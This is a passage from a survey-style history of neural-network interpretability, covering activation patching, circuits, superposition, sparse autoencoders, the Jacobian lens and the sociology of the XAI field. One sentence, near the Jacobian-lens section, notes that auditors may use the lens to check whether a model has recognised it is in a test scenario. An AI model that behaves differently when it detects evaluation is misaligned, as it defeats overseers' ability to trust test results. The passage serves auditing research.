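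Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the analysis of direct and indirect effects to language models. They studied gender stereotypes in GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", the smallest GPT-2 might give "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. Vig and colleagues then kept "nurse" in the sentence but set one internal part of the model to the value it had for "man", to measure how much of the change in the ratio passed through that part.

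Vig and colleagues also tested attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The smallest GPT-2 has 144. Changing ten of them had as much effect on the model's bias as changing all 144, and many of the other 134 reduced the effect. The researchers also found that the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total, which surprised them because the model is far from a weighted sum.

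### Testing a proposed algorithm

An indirect effect shows that a part matters but not what it represents. In the same month, April 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts proposed a stricter test in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They wrote down an algorithm that a network might be using, then checked whether swapping activations changed the output as the algorithm predicted.

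Their network was a version of Google's language model BERT that was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. Without "not", the inference is reversed, so if children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. The proposed algorithm first works out which word is more general, then reverses the answer if the sentence contains "not".

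Geiger and colleagues ran the network on one pair of sentences and replaced the activations at one place with those from a second pair. They called this an interchange intervention. If that place stores which word is more general, the network's answer should flip when the two pairs differ on this and stay the same otherwise. They tried all roughly seven million combinations of their 2,678 examples at the most promising of 36 places.

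Geiger and colleagues found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every swap had the predicted result. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been less than one hundred-millionth. So the match was not due to chance, but the largest group covered less than 4 per cent of the examples. They noted that their search was not exhaustive and that the network might store the relation in different places for different sentences.

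### Causal tracing

In February 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues published *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which used patching to look for facts inside GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They called their method causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". They added random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" until the model no longer gave this answer, then restored one internal state at a time from the run without noise.

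Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's name, and they developed a way to edit a fact by changing weights in those layers.

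In January 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing hardly predicts which layer is best to edit. Editing a different layer often worked as well or better. The success of the earlier edits had seemed to confirm the conclusion about where facts are stored, but a successful edit shows only that the changed weights can control the answer. The original fact may still be stored elsewhere.

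### Circuits

A circuit is a group of connected parts that together perform a recognisable task. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the study of circuits in *Zoom In* (March 2020), which examined a network that classifies photographs. One of its units detected cars. This unit's weights from a window detector were positive at the top and negative at the bottom, and its weights from a wheel detector were the reverse. The circuit can be read as an instruction to look for windows above wheels.

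Olah and colleagues hypothesized that networks consist of meaningful features joined by circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. A "feature" is something the network represents, such as a curve or a car. The researchers supported these hypotheses with a few detailed examples.

In 2021 the work moved from pictures to language, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, came out that December. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to it:

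list after a layer = list before the layer + what the layer's parts add

Since the parts only add to a shared list, a researcher can follow what one part adds and which later parts read it. Elhage and colleagues applied this to very small transformers with nothing but attention heads. In models with two layers, they found pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Ana Lopez" and later "Ana" again:

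1. A head in the first layer records at each word which word came before it, so the position of "Lopez" now carries a note of "Ana".
2. A head in the second layer, working at the second "Ana", searches for a position with that note and finds "Lopez".
3. It copies "Lopez" as the prediction for the next word.

They named the second head an induction head. Earlier studies had described single heads, and this explanation covered how two heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that it still covers only one part of the path from input to output.

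In November 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published *Interpretability in the Wild*, which describes the best-known circuit in a full language model. They studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They patched individual connections between attention heads and found three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name.

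The whole circuit had 26 heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues disabled everything else, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the average gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. Some heads in the circuit reduced this gap. Disabling the name movers reduced it by only about 5 per cent, because backup heads took over their function.

Scores like the 87 per cent also depend on how the experimenter disables the other parts. Mueller and colleagues list several options, including setting an activation to zero, its average, or its value on another input. In 2024, Joseph Miller and colleagues showed that such choices can greatly change how faithful a circuit appears to be. Finding circuits by hand was slow, and in 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated part of the search.

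### Superposition

In the layer after the car detector in *Zoom In*, the network spread its information about cars over several units that mainly detected dogs. Other units each responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A circuit made of such units is hard to read because no unit has a single meaning.

Olah and colleagues already used the word "superposition" for this in 2020. Elhage and colleagues worked out the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), in which they trained tiny networks to store more features than they had units. Two units, for example, can store three features if each feature has its own direction:

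feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0). The three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so all three readings are correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network detects both features but underestimates them. If all three are present, the activations cancel and every reading is 0.

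Superposition is useful when features seldom occur together. Most subjects are absent from any given sentence, so a language model could store far more features than it has units. Researchers demonstrated superposition in toy networks, but for large models it remains a hypothesis, though a widely accepted one. If it is correct, researchers should look for features in directions instead of individual units.

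### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to find those directions without being told what to look for. It is a small extra network, trained on the activations of the network under study. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f, in which almost every number is zero, and then rebuilds x from f:

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

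The autoencoder learns the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. Each entry of f is called a latent. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations x̂. The second penalises active latents, and λ sets the strength of this second penalty. Researchers find out what a latent stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

The penalty also distorts the result. If a single latent should have a value of 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which gives a value of 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. A worse problem arises when one feature always accompanies another, as "begins with S" accompanies the word "short". If all directions have length 1 and those of the two features are at right angles, two separate latents with a value of 1 incur a penalty of 2λ, while one latent for the combination has a value of √2 and incurs only 1.41λ. The autoencoder may therefore stop using its "begins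 with S" latent for "short". David Chanin and colleagues described this in 2024 and named it feature absorption.

Sparse coding is older than its use on networks. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to find a set of patterns from which they could rebuild small patches of photographs, with only a few patterns for each patch. The patterns were short edges at various angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to separate the different senses of a word in its embedding. Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun were probably the first to apply it to the internal activations of a transformer, BERT, in March 2021. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed sparse autoencoders as a remedy for superposition and tested them mainly on artificial data.

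Two papers brought the method into wide use in autumn 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September. Working with small open models, they found that the latents were easier to interpret than units, and that patching the latents in the "Mary and John" task located the cause of a behaviour more precisely. In October, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They divided the activations of 512 units in a one-layer model into more than 4,000 latents, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences.

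Researchers scaled up the method quickly in 2024. In May, Anthropic trained an autoencoder with about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main commercial models. When the researchers fixed a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. In June, OpenAI reported an autoencoder with 16 million latents for GPT-4. Its reconstructions left out enough that, when they replaced the real activations, GPT-4 performed only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

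### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Latents show what a model represents at one point, but not how it computes one thing from another. A transcoder is a sparse autoencoder with a different target. It receives the input to a block of hidden units and learns to predict the block's output:

loss = |block's output − prediction|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

A researcher can then replace the block with the transcoder and follow the weights from latent to latent. In June 2024, Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda used this method to find circuits.

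In March 2025, Anthropic applied a version of the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in two linked papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For a given prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the active latents with arrows showing how much each contributes to the next. They held the model's attention fixed when calculating these contributions, so the contributions to each latent simply add up.

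In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed latents for "Texas" between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" latents with latents for "California", the model answered "Sacramento", so it had used the intermediate step. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), a community article, also mentions the poetry planning and multilingual circuits that Anthropic traced in the same model. The model often chose a rhyming word before it began the line that ended with it.

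The graphs describe a substitute model, which gave the same answer as the original on only about half of the prompts. The researchers added a correction for each prompt that nobody can interpret. They reported that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts. The graphs did not explain the attention patterns.

### The case against sparse autoencoders

By early 2025, researchers were testing whether sparse autoencoders were more useful than simpler methods. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 datasets, some with little data or wrong labels, and found that probes using the autoencoders' latents had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones. On *AxBench*, a test by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, simple methods were better than autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering a model's output. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability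 team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Its ordinary probes had detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even kinds that were absent from the training data, while probes using latents did worse.

Other experiments raised doubts about whether the latents belong to the model. Thomas Heap and colleagues applied autoencoders to transformers with random weights and got latents that looked about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders from different random starting points on the same activations of a Llama model, and found that only about 30 per cent of the latents were the same.

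In February 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. On artificial data with known features, an autoencoder accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9 per cent of the features. On real models, autoencoders with partly random components scored almost as well as fully trained ones in common tests. This shows that those tests cannot distinguish good latents from bad ones, though it does not prove that trained latents are meaningless.

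Kenny Peng and colleagues gave the most useful reply in June 2025, arguing that autoencoders are poor at acting on known concepts but good at discovering unknown ones. The negative results mostly concern acting on known concepts. For example, a company that wants to detect requests for help with a cyberattack can collect examples and train a probe. An auditor who does not know what is wrong with a model has no such examples, but a list of active latents may suggest where to look. The auditor should still confirm any suggestion by changing the latent or the prompt and running the model again.

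In January 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues proposed dividing a network's weights, instead of its activations, into simple components. OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights were zero, so that their circuits would be easier to read. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations in plain English. These answers are easy to understand, but the model giving them may be guessing from the context.

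### The Jacobian lens

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs no autoencoder, according to its *A global workspace in language models* (2026). In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

They started from the logit lens, which an anonymous blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020. A language model turns the activations of its last layer into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer, as if every layer encoded information in the same way. Suppose the first activation in the last layer stands for "cat" and the second for "dog", but the later layers usually move a value from the first position to the second. If an earlier layer contains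 (1, 0), the logit lens gives "cat", although the model will probably predict "dog".

The Jacobian lens corrects for this with gradients:

J = average gradient of the last layer's activations with respect to the earlier layer's activations

word scores = W × J × activations of the earlier layer

W is the model's own conversion from activations to word scores, and the formula omits a rescaling step. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the gradients over 1,000 texts and over current and later positions. The average shows what an activation generally disposes the model to say, rather than its effect in one particular sentence. In the example, J moves the 1 to the second position, and the lens correctly outputs "dog".

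In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the output.

Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the model's activations. When the model had chosen a sport and was about to name it, the lens showed "Soccer". They swapped the activations along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, changing nothing else, and the model answered "Rugby". This test was partly circular, because they had chosen the directions for their effect on the model's words. A more informative experiment used a Spanish passage. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the wrong language and gave "Bonjour" as the language's word for "hello", but it continued the passage in Spanish. So the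 model used this representation to answer questions about the language but not to write in it.

To check whether these directions were special, the researchers found a model's full representation of a concept and split it into two parts. The part that the lens could read made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping this part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5 per cent, even though the researchers scaled both changes to the same size.

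They compared the readable part to a "global workspace", which in one theory of the brain is a small store of information that many specialised processes share. They took no position on whether a model has experiences. Anthropic published the paper with invited comments, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, found many parallels but important differences. For example, the brain keeps a thought active through loops between regions, while a language model passes information through its layers in one direction.

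Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He was convinced that models have some shared working memory and that the lens gives an approximate view of it. He expected the lens to help auditors form hypotheses, as sparse autoencoders do. He also expected it to be much easier to set up than sparse autoencoders, because ten short texts seemed enough to compute J.

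He also expected false alarms and omissions. The basic lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its directions are noisy, so removing one may remove only part of the concept. An auditor who sees "fake" in the lens while a model reads a test scenario has reason to investigate whether the model has recognised the test, but the model may have recognised it even if the word does not appear.

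## Why did the methods appear when they did, and why were some found twice?

Most methods for explaining trained models appeared soon after people began to use a new kind of model that predicted well but was hard to interpret. Military funding, European law and free software helped the field grow after about 2015, but they came too late to explain the early methods. Researchers sometimes found the same method twice because they worked in separate fields and because the idea behind many methods, removing something to see what changes, is obvious.

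### Counting the growth

Molnar and colleagues date the field's take-off to about 2015, based on an August 2020 search for "Interpretable Machine Learning" and "Explainable AI" in Google's search statistics and in Web of Science, an index of academic papers. This date is only a rough guide. They describe the Web of Science figures as numbers of papers in their text but as citations in their chart caption. Searching for these phrases also misses older papers that used other terms, such as "rule extraction", so the counts partly measure how the two phrases spread.

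AI research as a whole was growing too. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) counted about 3,000 papers from 2013 and 37,626 from 2022 in four AI fields on a large preprint server. A topic that kept the same share of AI research would therefore have grown about twelvefold.

Newer counts suggest that interpretability's share of language-processing research grew. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, found that papers on interpretability and analysis at two leading conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. This 78 per cent increase was the largest among the topics they compared, but their category is broad and includes studies of how robust models are.

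### AlexNet and other opaque models

The usual explanation for the growth is AlexNet, the network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. AlexNet fits the history of gradient heatmaps for photographs but cannot explain the earlier methods for single predictions. In late 2013 the Oxford group published its method, and Zeiler and Fergus published theirs, which they used to improve AlexNet. The methods for single predictions appeared between 2008 and 2010, and researchers tested them on other kinds of classifier.

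A better, broader explanation is that the inventors of these methods had accurate models they could not interpret. Back-propagation made networks with hidden units practical in 1986, and Gallant was extracting rules from networks by 1987. Breiman introduced permutation importance in the same paper as random forests, and Friedman introduced partial dependence plots in the same paper as gradient boosting. This explains when an idea was first used on a trained model, but not when it was first stated, since Shapley was thinking about games in 1951.

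People wanted explanations long before 2012. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) cites Gerald Peterson, who wrote in 1993 that nobody would use neural networks in critical applications without being convinced they were reliable. He thought this would require understanding their inner workings. The problem became urgent after 2012, when many more organisations had networks accurate enough to use.

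### "XAI" and DARPA

The abbreviation "XAI" comes from a computer game. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, described Full Spectrum Command, which trained US Army captains to lead an infantry company of about 120 simulated soldiers. After a mission, the captain could replay it, click on a soldier and choose questions about what the soldier's platoon was doing. The designers worried that, without explanations, players would blame the software for failures caused by their own orders.

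Programmers had written the soldiers' program as a hierarchy of tasks instead of training a model. For example, clearing a building led to clearing each floor and then each room. Van Lent and colleagues cited MYCIN and William Swartout's later work on expert systems as motivation, so the modern field's name comes from the older research on hand-written rules.

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, credit van Lent with the abbreviation XAI. They also repeat another survey's claim that it became popular after a publication by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The article they cite is from 2019, which is too late to explain a rise that began around 2015. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals is a more plausible cause.

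DARPA's programme, which began in May 2017, paid eleven teams to develop explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted explanations that helped human users. The programme built on existing research, including deconvnets, LIME and a 2015 method for learning short lists of rules. DARPA therefore helped to expand the field but did not prompt these earlier methods.

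### The right to an explanation

Beaudouin and colleagues date the revival of research to 2016 and attribute it to deep learning, the needs of industries where failures are dangerous, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted that April. The GDPR is a poor explanation for the start of the growth because LIME had been public since February, although some researchers may have anticipated the regulation, which lawmakers had debated for years.

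The regulation did start a long argument over whether people have a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in June 2016 that it would create one, and Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in December that it would not. The only passage that mentions an explanation of a particular decision is in the preamble, which is not binding. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and her colleagues took to mean a general description of the system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in 2017 that this does amount to a right to explanation, because the information has to be meaningful to the person affected. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result about them.

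This debate directly influenced one method. Wachter and Mittelstadt later wrote the 2017 paper on counterfactual explanations with Chris Russell, and proposed that companies could provide them regardless of what the law required. But Mannino and Koushik had published the underlying idea by 2000, so the debate contributed the name, a new formula and a large audience.

A legal duty alone was not enough to start a research boom. The EU's previous data-protection directive, from 1995, already gave people a right to know the logic involved in certain automated decisions, but no comparable growth in research followed for twenty years. The 2016 law arrived when many companies were adopting models they could not explain.

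### Free software

Free software probably helped spread the methods more than it helped people discover them. Molnar and colleagues list several packages that collect many methods, including iml and DALEX for R, and Alibi and InterpretML for Python. An analyst with such a package can make a partial dependence plot without reading Friedman's paper. The article introducing DALEX dates from 2018, after the growth had begun.

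Most users came to Shapley values through SHAP's free package rather than the Ljubljana group's 2010 method, which suggests how much software can matter to a method's adoption. But the package may not be the only reason, because SHAP also had a faster method for trees and reached a much larger field.

### Forgotten work

Hansen and Rieger argue that research on deep learning has become "somewhat myopic". In a busy field, they write, new papers leave little time to read older ones or to follow other subjects. Their main example is a 1993 review of expert systems that listed five requirements for a good explanation:

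- It should reasonably represent what the system does.
- Its users should be able to understand it.
- It should contain enough detail to justify the decision.
- It should not dominate the cost of building the system.
- It should not slow the system down much.

Hansen and Rieger say that Lipton, in 2016, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, in 2017, discussed similar requirements without knowing of this list. The overlap is only partial. For example, Hansen and Rieger match Lipton's "causality" to the requirement for enough detail, but Lipton was concerned with whether a model's associations reveal causes in the world, which a detailed account of the model's reasoning may not show.

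Their other example comes from brain imaging, which Hansen knew well because he had co-written the 1995 paper on saliency maps. By 2003, brain researchers were checking the reliability of their maps by making one from each half of the data. If a voxel's importance is 5.0 in one map and 5.2 in the other, the result is probably stable, but not if the values are 9 and 1. The researchers could then divide each voxel's importance by its standard deviation, so that unstable areas faded. In 2020, Molnar and colleagues still listed the lack of uncertainty measures among the challenges for interpretability methods.

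Studies of citations support part of this argument. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) examined 71,500 papers on language processing and found a sharp fall in citations of older work. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) extended the question to 20 fields and dates the abrupt drop in language processing to 2015. Nguyen and Eger compared the average age of the works that papers cite, in years:

| Field | 2013 | 2022 |
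|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (general) | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Statistical methods | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 |

Nguyen and Eger attribute the fall to the speed of AI research and do not consider it a bias. They may be right, because growth in a field's output can by itself lower the average age of references. Suppose authors choose their references at random from the past 30 years. If the field publishes the same number of papers every year, the average reference is 15.5 years old. If its output grows by 30 per cent a year, the average is only about 4.3 years, because most of the papers are recent.

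The same calculation shows how researchers can overlook older work without being careless. Papers at least 20 years old make up 37 per cent of the literature in the steady field but less than 1 per cent in the growing one, so a newcomer to the growing field who reads widely but at random will rarely come across them.

These figures cover whole fields and do not show what interpretability researchers knew. The 2013 Oxford paper does not cite the 1995 saliency maps, but the papers that introduced integrated gradients and SHAP both acknowledge earlier uses of their formulas.

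A later method may also differ from the earlier one in important ways. The saliency maps of 1995 and 2013 show different quantities. Mannino and Koushik wrote for managers rather than rejected applicants, and Shapley's formula was impractical for models with many features until researchers found faster ways to calculate it. In these cases, reading the older work would have saved the later researchers only part of their effort. This defence is weaker for the 1993 requirements and the brain researchers' checks, which later researchers could have used almost unchanged.

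### The "mechanistic" split

Language researchers made a similar complaint about newcomers who called their own work "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in a series of articles on circuits that began in March 2020. Olah has said he wanted to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to doubt. In 2021, his group at Anthropic compared the work to reverse engineering, in which a programmer recovers readable source code from a finished program.

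This was a new direction in research on images, where saliency maps dominated, but language researchers were already using probes, studying individual units and changing activations. They had held a popular annual workshop on the subject since 2018, and one of their main conferences had a section for it from 2020. Machine-learning researchers paid more attention to images at the time. At one major machine-learning conference in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the leading computer-vision conference as cited any of the leading language-processing ones.

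When Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, the two communities had little contact. Many of the newcomers joined from outside the field because they feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous AI development. Popular introductions to their work often began the history of the subject in 2021 or 2022.

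The newcomers therefore sometimes credited methods to the wrong people. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda attributed activation patching to a paper published that year by Kevin Meng et al., although Vig et al. and Geiger et al. had applied it to language models in 2020. In 2023, the language researcher Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

Saphra and Wiegreffe had both studied language models before the newcomers arrived, and they report the newcomers' views only briefly. Nanda's guide said the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and its taste in research problems, but did not claim that all the methods were new. The newcomers' patching and probing methods were older, and their best claim to novelty is the aim of recovering a network's whole algorithm. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies.

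The word itself has become less useful. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings in use:

- research that identifies causes inside a network
- any research on a network's internal parts
- anything by members of Olah's and Nanda's community
- all research on interpreting AI

The widest meaning spread partly because the newcomers brought students and millions of dollars in grants, which gave other researchers a reason to adopt the label. Some mechanistic researchers now also use gradient attribution, the kind of method Olah had wanted to distinguish his work from.

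### One structure behind many methods

Unifying papers offer another explanation for repeated discoveries. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 methods all simulate the removal of features and differ in only three choices. A researcher has to decide how to remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour to examine, and how to summarise each feature's influence. These are the choices behind six methods from earlier sections:

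| Method | How it removes features | What it examines | How it summarises the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance (2001) | Draws other values from the data | Error over a dataset | Removes one feature at a time |
| Lipovetsky and Conklin's regression shares (2001) | Fits a new regression | Error over a dataset | Shapley value |
| Ljubljana group's first method for sets (2009) | Trains a new model | One prediction | Shapley value |
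| Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) | Averages over possible values | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Occlusion (2013) | Replaces pixels with a fixed value | One prediction | Removes one patch at a time |
| LIME for images (2016) | Replaces patches with a fixed value | One prediction | Fits a weighted sum |

The bank approves anyone with a job or a guarantor, and Carla has both. Her scores change as we change one choice in the method at a time. If removing a fact means setting it to "no", removing one fact at a time gives each a score of 0. With the same kind of removal, the Shapley value of each fact is 1/2. If removal instead means averaging over the possible values, the Shapley value of each fact is 1/8.

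Covert and colleagues created more than 60 new methods by recombining the choices. They describe the differences between existing methods as often "minor, interchangeable design choices". Yet in Carla's case, these choices determine whether her job appears to matter at all. The framework also does not settle which choice is right. Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional convention for absent features fits the standard rules of probability, but this does not answer that convention's critics in the dispute over SHAP.

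Their shorter paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), calls it "remarkable" that so many researchers arrived at the same principle somewhat independently. It suggests that removal may come naturally to people, who often explain an event by imagining it without one of its causes. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher John Stuart Mill described a formal version called the method of difference. If two cases differ in only one circumstance, and the effect occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is at least part of the cause. The link to psychology is speculative, but it would explain why a statistician working with random forests and a computer scientist working with photographs could reach the same idea without reading each other's work.

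Another framework includes methods that use gradients. Tessa Han and colleagues showed in 2022 that eight methods, including occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all approximate the model near one case with a simpler function. As *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains, they differ only in how they define the neighbourhood and how they measure error. These differences help explain why the methods can disagree about the same prediction. For example, Ben's income appears to matter only if the neighbourhood is wide enough.

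A shared framework can also save researchers from proving the same result separately for each method. Gevaert (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, used one to find conditions under which a group of methods has a desired property, and to develop faster approximations of existing methods.

The same calculation also appears outside feature attribution. Cook removed cases from a regression in 1977, Mozer and Smolensky removed units from a network in 1988, and Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko removed features from a prediction in 2008. They were studying data, internal parts and inputs respectively, so someone searching for earlier work on one could easily have missed the other two.
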